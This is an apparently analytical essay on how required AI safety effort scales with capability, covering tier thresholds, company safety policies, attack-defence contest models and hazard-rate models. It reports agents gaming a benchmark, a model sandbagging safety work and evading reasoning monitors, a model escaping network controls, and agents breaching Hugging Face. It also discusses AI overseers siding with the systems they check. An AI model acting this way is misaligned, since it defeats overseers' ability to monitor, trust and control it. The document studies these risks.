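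In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In 60 hours it found about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, while the released model closed 72%. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score, and the unfinished version had already had some alignment training.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At that rate, running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, excluding graphics processors. If AI made all safety research this cheap, the required tax would probably fall.

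But these ten failures come from the part of safety research that already has metrics, and people had built and checked the benchmarks beforehand. That work mattered because agents that optimised a single benchmark found nothing that generalised. The study has no benchmarks for new or very rare failures, and it didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when a model works for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. They worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, which gets feedback more easily.

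The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. The rate is weak evidence about future agents, which may hide their cheating better.

### Is safety research falling behind?

The August study doesn't measure how much the same agents would speed up capability research, so it can't show whether the gap is widening. METR's November tests suggest that AI is still poor at designing the evaluations that such agents need.

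The metrics also become less reliable over time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as tests. Developers then have to rebuild them, so measurement is part of the ongoing safety effort. The tests are still somewhat informative, since models that scored better on one of them also tended to behave better in real use.

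Theoretical work may be slower to automate than experiments. David Demitri Africa, an alignment researcher, passes on the view that brute force can partly replace intuition in machine-learning experiments. In theoretical computer science, it is hard to check whether a formal problem matches the real one. If theoretical work is slower to automate, AI would make good mathematicians more valuable to safety research.

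Much of the difference could be due to neglect. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, notes that developers have benchmarks for automating capability research, but only narrow ones for safety research. A large safety benchmark might lead companies to compete on it, which would lower the peak. It might also reveal models that hold back. frmsaul cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research tasks. A model that tries harder at capability work than at safety work raises the required tax, even if it is equally good at both.

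The peak in required safety effort may be close. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to speed up its own development within a year or two, which could soon produce billions of agents better than the best people at almost everything. He formerly led safety at the US government's main AI agency, and he thinks no proposed fix for AI cheating and lying is reliable yet. If Christiano's forecast and Cotton-Barratt's placement of the peak are both right, the field has little time to finish the research.

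### The value of work on either side of the peak

We return to the example, with a field whose tax is always 10%. We define the requirement as the effort that gives even odds, and use the logistic function with k = 3.

| Capability effort | Safety effort done | Chance that it is enough | Value of one more researcher-year (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.30 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 11% | 3.0 |
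| 10 million | 1 million | 98% | 0.07 |
| 100 million | 10 million | 99.8% | 0.0005 |

Each row covers only one capability level. A funder who looked only at the first row would conclude that safety was nearly assured and that another researcher-year was worth 0.3 in a million. But if that work still counts in full when capability effort reaches 1 million, it is worth 3 in a million. If only a tenth of it still counts, the funder's figure is about right.

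Work done after the peak may be worth even less than the table suggests. Suppose the same unknown factor makes the problem harder or easier at every level. The field then gets through all four levels if and only if it gets through the second, where its effort ratio is lowest. Its chance of doing so is 11%, and work done after the peak can't raise it.

The largest mistakes concern research aimed at the peak itself. A new method of overseeing superintelligent systems might halve the one-off research required, from 190,000 to 95,000 researcher-years. At the peak, this would raise the chance that the field has done enough from 11% to 46%. At the first level, the chance would be 99.9% with or without the method, because systems at that level don't need it. At 10 million, it would rise from 98% to 99%. An evaluator who tested the method on weak systems, or judged its value by the risk those systems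 pose, would find it almost worthless.

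## Requirements that jump at capability tiers

All the research needed at a peak could be required at once. In the step model, the requirement stays flat across a range of capability, called a tier, because the same safety methods work on every system in that range. At some threshold those methods stop working, and the requirement jumps to a higher level and stays there until the next threshold.

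On logarithmic axes this curve is a staircase. The requirement exponent b is 0 within a tier, but the steps give the curve a positive average slope over many tiers. If there is one step for every tenfold rise in capability and each step doubles the requirement, the average slope is about 0.3. If each step multiplies the requirement by ten, the average slope is 1, the same as for a proportional requirement. An analyst with data from only one tier would measure b = 0 and might conclude that researchers had solved alignment permanently.

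### How much work carries over

The transfer share is the fraction of safety work on one tier that still counts at the next. Suppose the next tier needs 100 units of safety effort and researchers have done 50 on the current one. If the transfer share is 0.2, then 10 of those units count and 90 remain. If it is 0.8, then 40 count and 60 remain.

A field that does 20 units of work a year, all aimed at the next tier, would meet that tier's requirement in 4.5 years if 20% of earlier work carries over between tiers, and in 3 years if 80% does. If it kept working on the current tier instead, it would need 22.5 years or 3.75 years. The losses compound, so work done two tiers early keeps 4% of its value in the first case and 64% in the second.

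If everyone knew that the next tier needed exactly 100 units, only the 100th unit would affect readiness. Uncertainty about the requirement spreads that value over nearby units. The table uses the logistic success function, with 100 units giving even odds of being ready. The 90% range for the true requirement is 37 to 267 units with k = 3 and 75 to 134 with k = 10.

| Units that already count at the next tier | Gain from one more unit aimed at it, k = 3 (percentage points) | Gain, k = 10 (percentage points) |
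|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | almost 0 |
| 40 | 0.42 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.84 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.005 |

Extra safety work is worth very little when the field is far below the requirement and most when the field has nearly met it. The more precisely people know the requirement, the more the value of extra work is concentrated near it.

One more unit of work on the current tier adds only the transfer share times these amounts. With k = 3, it adds 0.34 points if the share is 0.8 and 0.006 if the share is 0.2. Cutting the share to a quarter cuts the value of the work 57-fold, because the share discounts the earlier 50 units as well as the new one. If other people will do 50 units of work on the next tier before it arrives, the gap is much smaller, and one more unit on the current tier adds 0.65 points at a share of 0.8 and 0.15 at a share of 0.2.

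As with a fixed requirement, slowing capability growth helps only by postponing the deadline, which here is when capability reaches the next threshold. If 40 units of safety work count toward the requirement and the field adds 20 a year, a one-year delay raises the chance of being ready from 6% to 18%.

Nobody knows where the thresholds are, and averaging the required effort over their possible locations gives a smooth curve. But that average is a poor guide to how much safety work to do. If the requirement is equally likely to be 20 units or 100, the average is 60, which is three times what is needed if the requirement is 20 and 40 units too few if it is 100.

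### Arguments for a real break

The best-known argument for a break is Soares (2022), *A central AI alignment problem*. Soares, of MIRI, expects that AI systems will at some point start working very well in domains far from their training, including ones that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that a system's alignment will not generalise along with its capabilities. In a follow-up post, Soares adds that the turn would probably break many of the alignment properties a system already has. In the step model, the turn is a large jump with a transfer share near zero.

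*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. One argument is that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, so a model that has learned from human writing what people want could apply that knowledge in situations where it can't yet act competently. The review traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems act on their own and how much people supervise them, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. If the threshold does depend on supervision, developers can partly control where it lies, because they decide how much autonomy to give a system.

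Yudkowsky's "first critical try" produces a jump even if every method works as well as before. In the earlier example of a method with 20 independent assumptions, a 36% chance that all of them hold is acceptable while developers can retry. If they get only one attempt and want a 90% chance of success, each assumption needs a 99.5% chance of holding, up from 95%. If halving an assumption's chance of failure still takes twice the effort, the required effort rises by a factor of about 9.5. All the earlier work still counts, so this argument alone implies a big step with a high transfer share, whereas Soares's argument implies a low transfer share.

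Scales that rank alignment difficulty by method are weaker evidence for such jumps. Sammy Martin's ten-level scale runs from alignment by default, through training on human feedback and more elaborate kinds of oversight, to alignment being impossible. Its levels describe how hard the problem might turn out to be, much like the unknown factor X in the first section. They imply jumps in the required effort only if today's models sit at one level and superintelligence at a higher one.

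### Telling a jump from a steep slope

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that seem to show AI abilities arriving abruptly. They compare abilities with log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, models could hold a fluent conversation at about 0.99 and make good use of step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91, and they showed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year before a model at about 0.76 began to solve them.

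Pachocki says it would have been hard to predict that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. This is good evidence that developers can't predict where a dangerous ability will appear, which would leave them little time to prepare for it, but weaker evidence that the required safety effort jumps.

Smooth improvement in skill can look sudden when only complete success counts. If an attack takes ten steps and a model's chance of getting each one right rises from 70% to 90%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 3% to 35%. The danger still rises suddenly, since an attacker who completes only nine of the ten steps does little harm. But developers who measured each step separately would be able to anticipate the rise.

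The perplexity scale may also exaggerate the jumps. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores because most of the progress between them came from training after the text-prediction stage. Any rise in required safety effort over those years would look like a vertical jump on this scale, however gradual it was. Zvi also reports philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. Zvi doubts this, but OpenAI admits it tested on little data. The data came from OpenAI's internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

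A better test would apply one safety method to many models spaced closely in capability, such as versions of one model saved during training. If the requirement jumps, the method should work equally well up to some version and then fail on the next. If the requirement rises smoothly, the method should get steadily worse.

The closest thing to such data covers only two models. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that its models write before they act. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on tests without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. The method seems to be weakening gradually rather than failing suddenly,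 but two models are too few to establish the pattern.

Smooth results so far are also only weak evidence against a break that Soares expects only in much stronger systems. Someone might think there is a 50% chance of a break during the next four tenfold rises in capability, equally likely in each. After one rise without a break, the chance of a break in the remaining three should fall only to 43%. After two, the chance of a break in the remaining two should be 33%.

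### Tiers in company policies

The main AI companies' safety policies require stronger safeguards when models reach set capability thresholds. Anthropic modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. From 2023, each AI Safety Level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required, and Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards fell short. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, rebuilt the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports and withdrew the pledge to pause for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor. In those cases, Anthropic may now cross a capability threshold without meeting the next safeguard requirement, whereas the old policy required it to stop until it did.

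Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. The first version, in 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that includes improvements in algorithms as well as increases in computing power. Regular tests before a model reaches a critical level give the company time to prepare, as long as the model doesn't pass that level between two tests.

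OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It defines the cybersecurity levels as follows.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Put strong safeguards in place before release and before large-scale internal use |
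| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Requirements that jump at a threshold don't imply that the danger jumps there too. One test for Critical self-improvement is whether a model lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Speed-up is continuous, and a model that gave a 4.9-fold speed-up would be almost as dangerous as one that reached five. OpenAI has to set the threshold somewhere because it can't redesign its safeguards after every small improvement.

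With fewer thresholds, requirements rise more at each one. The first version of OpenAI's framework had four levels, and *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that the lower two, Low and Medium, helped people judge how close a model was to danger. Developers who can tell they are approaching a threshold can start on the next tier's work earlier. OpenAI partly allows for this for self-improvement, where it says it must have made significant progress on the safety investments for Critical by the time a model reaches High.

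OpenAI had done less to define its response to the Critical tier. After the 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company hadn't yet worked out that response, which it needed sixteen months later.

### What Astra's Critical rating cost

OpenAI released its first model with a High rating for cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was then unreleased. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training.

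On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. In expert tests described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that could take control of a computer when the browser opened a web page. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

The effects of the rating are hard to separate from those of another event in the same weeks. In July, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by tightening its controls on all its strongest models. The table draws on OpenAI's two posts about Astra and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

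| Cost | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models | Hugging Face breach |
| Largest planned training run on hold until 28 August | Both |
| Monitoring that uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors | Both |
| Astra work paused until it met stricter controls | Critical rating |
| Advanced cybersecurity use limited at first to a small group of testers | Critical rating |
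| Some legitimate tasks slowed or stopped by mistake | Mostly the Critical rating |

The delays were short for what OpenAI regards as an unprecedented kind of danger. The step in required safety work may have been small, earlier work may have covered most of it, or OpenAI may have released the model before it had done enough. The company believes its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, but it wrote the standard they had to meet and was still defining parts of that standard in August.

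Crossing the threshold added a fixed amount to the requirement and also made it rise faster afterwards. Rebuilding the research environment is mostly a one-off cost, but monitoring costs grow with use, as they do for Anthropic's agents. A funder who counted only the jump would therefore underestimate what a widely used model needs.

Astra gives some idea of which safety work carries over between tiers. OpenAI built on the classifiers it had developed to detect misuse of GPT-5.6, and it checked that users could not revive old jailbreaks. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cybersecurity requests, up from 59% for Sol. Isolation carried over less well, because OpenAI had to rebuild the environments where it trains and tests models. Monitoring of written reasoning still works in most conditions but has become less reliable, so the share that carries over to the next tier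 may be lower still. Nobody has quantified any of these shares.

### Changes since the launch

The extra work continued after Astra's release. On 20 September, a research model in training got past OpenAI's network controls and reached the internet. IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* says the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A week after the escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues.

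By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says these requirements slow releases, and names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back. A review at each stage catches problems a capability test could miss, because the same model becomes more dangerous with access to the internet or a company's code. OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

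Pachocki wants the whole industry to adopt stepped requirements. In his proposal, developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to monitoring written reasoning. Further limits would follow. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models were about to pass a limit, and the first test would assess how well they could monitor the models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

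This proposal would turn the step model into a rule, with the work done before the threshold instead of after it. But laboratories' perplexity scores are hard to compare, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's. The score also misses gains from reasoning, so a model could acquire a dangerous ability without coming closer to the limit. The proposal leaves open who would enforce it. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, a decision the company says was unrelated to any security incident.

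## Contests between attack and defence

The safeguards that a capability tier requires may depend on who is trying to defeat them. A filter that stops hobbyists from misusing a model may not stop a criminal group with a large budget. In contests like this, the required effort depends on what the adversary invests. More capable AI helps both sides, since a model that finds software flaws can help programmers fix them and thieves exploit them. The requirement curve then depends on what happens when both sides get stronger.

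### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied warfare and computer security in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* and found that as both sides invest more, the balance tends to favour attack at first and defence later. They let the ratio of attack to defence needed to win change with the amounts invested, whereas strategists had often treated it as fixed. Under a fixed ratio, if $3 million of attack is just enough to beat $1 million of defence, then $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million.

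Suppose a program has N unknown flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. The attacker can use any flaw that the defender hasn't also found. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have

usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use | Reduction if the defender finds one more | Increase if the attacker finds one more |
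|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Early on, the attacker and defender rarely find the same flaws, so most of the flaws the defender fixes are ones the attacker would have missed anyway. Later, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, and the attacker has few left to use.

In an invasion, defenders who don't know where the attack will come spread their troops along the border, while attackers concentrate theirs. In one of Garfinkel and Dafoe's examples, the border has ten points, each with room for a limited number of troops, and attackers need twice the defenders' numbers at a point to break through. If the armies are equal, the force that gets through is largest when each army could fill two or three points. It falls to zero when each could fill five, because the defenders can then hold every point. France's Maginot Line left the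 Belgian border uncovered, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

The software model also gives a requirement curve. If a program has 100 flaws, the defender can leave the attacker only one usable flaw by finding 50 if the attacker finds 2, 90 if the attacker finds 10, and 99 if the attacker finds all 100. The requirement rises steeply and then levels off because the program runs out of flaws. If more capable systems also contain more flaws, that plateau rises with capability.

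### Whether defenders can cover everything

According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, this pattern arises if defence wins wherever it has full coverage, enough investment covers every point, the attacker can find gaps at lower investment, and the attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere. The condition that enough investment covers every point is the most doubtful.

Scaling up both missile attack and missile defence probably favours the attacker. If a warship's interceptors let one missile in ten through, 10 missiles score one hit and 100 score ten, even if the ship fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger attack. The ship can't fill the sky with interceptors because they would get in each other's way. Swarms of defensive drones might do better, since they can hover and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

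Filters against misuse of AI resemble missile defence if every harmful request has some chance of getting through. Even at the 91.5% refusal rate OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, ten times as many harmful requests would get ten times as many answers, and attackers can use AI to write the requests.

Adding layers of defence can offset this. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) shows that the number of attacks needed to get through rises exponentially with the number of independent defences. Suppose each layer stops half the attacks that reach it. Keeping the chance that any attack succeeds at one in a thousand then takes 20 layers against a thousand attacks and 30 against a million. But each layer may slow users down or add expense. The layers also have to fail independently, and layers built from closely related AI models may not.

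Another approach is to keep finding and fixing weaknesses. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that this eventually covers a finite set of possible attacks if each remaining attack has at least some minimum chance of discovery in every round of testing, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. If the minimum chance is 1%, about 1,840 rounds are enough to cover a million attacks with 99% probability, and about 2,300 to cover 100 million.

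This makes large attack surfaces look easy to defend, but only because the chance of finding each attack stays at 1%. If testers find one attack per round, however many there are, the chance of finding any particular attack is inversely proportional to the total, and the number of rounds needed grows slightly faster than the number of attacks. Further training can also undo earlier safety training, which breaks the third condition.

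The set of possible attacks may be infinite. Models that accept longer conversations are open to attacks that don't fit into shorter ones. Majumdar and Chavan show that if there are infinitely many attacks, a defence can eventually cover each one and still leave others uncovered at every moment. Safety effort would then have to continue for as long as attackers kept looking for new attacks.

### Ratios and differences

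Often nobody can list the points of attack. Economists then use a contest function, which turns the two sides' efforts directly into a probability of winning. The ratio form comes from Gordon Tullock's work on groups that spend money to win favours from government. Stergios Skaperdas later derived it from general axioms, such as the rule that a third party's effort doesn't affect how two others fare against each other. With defence D and attack A, the defender wins with probability

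p = D^k / (D^k + A^k)

This is the logistic success function from the first section, with the attacker's effort in place of the requirement R.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed the difference form, in which only the gap between the two efforts matters:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−h(D − A)))

Here h is the slope, which sets how much each unit of lead counts. The table uses k = 1 and h = 0.2.

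| Defence against attack | Ratio form: defender wins | Ratio form: gain from one more unit of defence (percentage points) | Difference form: defender wins | Difference form: gain from one more unit of defence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 4 | 60% | 4.0 | 60% | 4.8 |
| 60 against 40 | 60% | 0.40 | 98% | 0.35 |
| 4 against 6 | 40% | 6.0 | 40% | 4.8 |
| 40 against 60 | 40% | 0.60 | 2% | 0.35 |
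| 60 against 60 | 50% | 0.42 | 50% | 5.0 |

When the defender's effort is 6 and the attacker's is 4, the two forms give the defender almost exactly the same chance of winning, about 60%. If both efforts grow tenfold, the ratio form still gives the defender a 60% chance, while the difference form makes the side with the modest lead almost certain to win. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* that multiplying both efforts by the same number doesn't change the chances in the ratio form, and adding the same number to both doesn't change them in the difference form. Adding 100 to the original efforts, for example, lowers the defender's chance to 50.5% in the ratio form but leaves it at 60% in the difference form.

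In the ratio form, one more unit of defence is worth k p(1 − p)/D, so its value falls by nine tenths when both sides grow tenfold. In the difference form it is worth h p(1 − p), which depends only on the gap between the sides. One more unit adds 5 percentage points in a level contest whether each side has 6 units or 6,000. A funder who believes the difference form would value additional safety work highly while the sides are close, and very little once either is far ahead.

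The two forms also imply different amounts of required effort. To win 98% of the time in the ratio form, the defender needs 49 times the attacker's effort, or 196 units against 4 and 1,960 against 40. If attackers' effort grows in proportion to capability, so does the required effort, as in constant-share rules. In the difference form, the defender needs about 19.5 units more than the attacker, or 23.5 against 4 and 59.5 against 40. The defender must match each unit the attacker adds, but the required ratio of defender's to attacker's effort falls towards one to one.

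Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit battles on open, uniform ground with full information, and the difference form to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. In the ratio form, a side that spends nothing always loses to one that spends anything, whereas in the difference form it still has some chance of winning, 31% against an attack of 4. The difference form seems more realistic for a small company with no security staff, which may escape a break-in because no attacker gets round to targeting it.

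The choice between the ratio and difference forms also depends on how analysts measure effort. Jia and colleagues note that the two forms are equivalent up to a logarithm. Epoch AI's capability index behaves roughly like the logarithm of task length, so applying the difference form to the index is in effect applying the ratio form to task length. The difference form is a much stronger assumption when applied to computing power. A 1% lead would give the defender a 50.5% chance of winning at 10.1 units against 10, but an 88% chance at 1,010 against 1,000. It is hard to see why a 1% lead should matter so much more just because both sides have more computing power.

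There is little direct evidence about which form applies to AI. Hwang's *Contest Success Functions* (2009) found no consensus about which is more plausible, and fitted both to battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. Those results may not carry over to software, where an attacker can copy a working exploit with almost no effort. Measurements of how much robustness AI models gain as they and their attackers scale up would be more relevant.

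### Which safety problems are contests

Computer security fits the contest model best, because both sides choose how much to spend and both can use AI. Deliberate misuse also fits, because people who want a model's help with a crime try to get around its safeguards. The contest may continue after they succeed, such as between someone spreading a disease and the people making vaccines. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing (tricking people into giving access) and attacks with pathogens to future work, so their pattern may not hold there.

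Honest mistakes aren't contests. A model that misreads a medical record isn't looking for the cases that its developers failed to test.

Misalignment is a contest only if the system itself acts as the adversary, for example by hiding its behaviour from a monitor. The required safety effort then depends on how well the system can hide its behaviour. If training gives a system the wrong goal but the system doesn't resist correction, developers still have a hard problem, but they aren't competing against the system.

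Even for a system that does resist, the analogy has weaknesses. Unlike a bank facing a burglar, developers build the system they are defending against. They can change its goals, restrict its access, examine its internal workings and repeat the same test many times.

Contest theory is also largely about how much each side chooses to invest given what the other invests. A misaligned model has no separate budget, because its ability to evade comes from the same training that makes it useful. Developers therefore choose its "investment", at least in part.

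The contest is also harder for the defender than the standard one because an AI overseer may side with the system it is meant to check. In the ratio form, a defender with 6 units against an attacker's 4 wins 60% of the time. Losing one unit lowers this to 56%, and having that unit switch sides lowers it to 50%. The value of adding AI overseers therefore depends on the chance that developers can trust them.

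Disaster may also occur without an adversary. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a contest function determines only how rival developers share profits. A defender who won every contest with attackers would still face the risk from the technology itself.

A model can behave like an adversary even if it has no adversarial goal, because training against a monitor can teach it to hide its misbehaviour. The contest model therefore seems useful for work on monitoring and on training against detectors, and less useful for work on giving models the right goals.

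### AI and the balance in computer security

Recent analyses disagree about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in computer security, partly because they define the balance between the two differently. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several definitions, including how difficult attacks are, how much damage they do and how far they let one state coerce another. AI could make break-ins harder but more damaging, which would favour defenders if the balance is judged by difficulty and attackers if it is judged by damage.

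Part of the argument that AI favours attackers is that many organisations can't keep up. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that many struggle with basic security, and that AI could carry out an attack in minutes, before anyone responds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly contrasts organisations that lag behind with firms that can afford the best defences. It also cites the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to increase the number and complexity of products to defend, but thinks it may help people design them with fewer weaknesses.

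The argument that AI favours defence depends on defenders finding nearly all the flaws. Chauvin argues in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that people have so far searched only a small part of the world's software, so attackers and defenders seldom find the same flaws. AI makes the search much more thorough. Chauvin expects this to favour defence in the long run but predicts a difficult 2026 and 2027, because fixes take time to reach users. Attacks that rely on already discovered flaws would still favour offence. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that if both sides use similar tools, they may find more of the same flaws, which also helps the defender. Defenders had not found nearly all the flaws by September 2026, when Astra could still find unknown ones in a hardened browser.

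Slow repairs change the long-run result as well as the transition. Suppose the defender in the earlier example fixes only 80% of the flaws it finds. The number of flaws the attacker can use peaks at about 31, when each side has found about 60, and falls only to 20 when both have found all 100. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, expect defence to win eventually for phones, browsers and major internet services, which are easy to update. They worry about cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems, and think a few years of constant hacks are possible. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on old software whose flaws defenders can find but can't reliably fix.

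Attackers may also use AI to weaken defences. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models this as a ratio-form contest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an undefended company has a 50% chance of a breach, and AI defences cut that to 20%. If attackers' AI doubles the strength of the attack, the chance rises to 33%. If it also makes those defences two thirds less effective, the chance returns to 50%. The more a company has spent on defence, the more attackers gain from learning to evade it, so extra spending loses part of its benefit.

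Bono finds that a company with many systems to protect can spread its defences so thinly that they have almost no effect. In the example, the chance of a breach at each system would approach 67%, the same as with no AI defence. If information about an attack on one system fully helps to detect attacks on the others, the number of systems no longer matters. Companies would gain from sharing such information, but each has little reason to pay for it, and Bono argues that they spend too much on private defences that only send attackers elsewhere. This last argument goes beyond the formal model, and Bono's results depend on quantities that nobody has measured for real attackers.

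Developers can affect the balance by choosing who gets a model first. In the software example, if both sides find 50 flaws, the attacker can use 25. If only the defender has the stronger tool, and the defender finds 50 flaws while the attacker finds 10, the attacker can use 5. OpenAI's decision to limit Astra's advanced cybersecurity use to a small group at first could give defenders a head start, though the advantage shrinks once attackers get similar models.

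*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and says this depends partly on access to models, research funding and deployment standards. Defenders in critical sectors, for example, need to know that an AI tool is reliable before they use it, and no standard way of checking exists. Attackers can use unreliable tools, because a failed attack usually does them little harm. Work on testing defensive tools could therefore help defenders more than work on making those tools stronger.

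## Requirements implied by risk-per-month models

A contest function gives the chance of winning one contest, but many models of AI risk instead use a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per month or year given that none has happened yet. Any such model implies a requirement curve, which can be found by setting the model's formula equal to a hazard rate that people would accept and solving for the amount of safety.

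### Hazard as a ratio

The growth model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner began as a 2019 draft that Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote alone. An economy divides its workers and scientists between goods that people consume and goods that prevent catastrophes, such as pollution control. Consumption stands in for dangerous technology, because the technologies that raise it also create new risks. The hazard rate is

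hazard = constant × C^ε / (safety output)^β

Here C is total consumption. A 1% rise in C raises the hazard by about ε%, and a 1% rise in safety output lowers it by about β%. To keep the hazard constant, safety output has to grow in proportion to C^(ε/β), so the requirement exponent b is ε/β. If ε is 1 and β is 0.5, doubling consumption requires four times the safety output. If ε is 0.5 and β is 1, it requires about 1.4 times.

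The requirement grows faster than consumption exactly when ε is greater than β. Consumption and safety goods are produced in the same way, so if an economy always puts the same share of its people into safety, both grow at the same long-run rate. The hazard then grows at ε − β times that rate. If ε − β is 0.5 and growth is 3% a year, the hazard doubles every 46 years. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the hazard would double every 4.6 years.

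A fixed share keeps the hazard constant only when ε equals β, which Aschenbrenner calls a "knife-edge" assumption. Some earlier economic models made this assumption implicitly by supposing that a constant tax on consumption could permanently avert each of a fixed set of catastrophes. The need for two unrelated numbers to match counts against treating a proportional requirement as the natural default. According to the draft, an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if ε is too far above β and the returns to research diminish quickly.

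Under a constant hazard, the chance of survival also shrinks toward zero over time. At 1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a century and a less than 1% chance of surviving five. Humanity has a lasting chance of survival only if the hazard, added up over all future years, is finite, so the hazard has to fall. For example, a hazard that starts at 0.1% a year and falls by 1% of its value each year adds up to 0.1, which gives a total risk of 9.5%.

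Suppose ε and β are both 1 and consumption grows 2% a year. Safety output must then grow 2% a year to hold the hazard constant and 3% a year, 1.5 times as fast as consumption, to lower it by 1% a year. If consumption grew 20% a year, the same reduction would require safety output to grow 21% a year, only 1.05 times as fast as consumption. A limit on total risk therefore gives an exponent that depends on the speed of progress, which is also why economists disagree about whether faster progress would lower total risk.

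### Later and milder forms

The term "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe how a later version of the growth model changes the formula. The amount of safety output drops out, and the hazard depends instead on x, the fraction of output that people consume:

hazard = constant × C^ε × x^β

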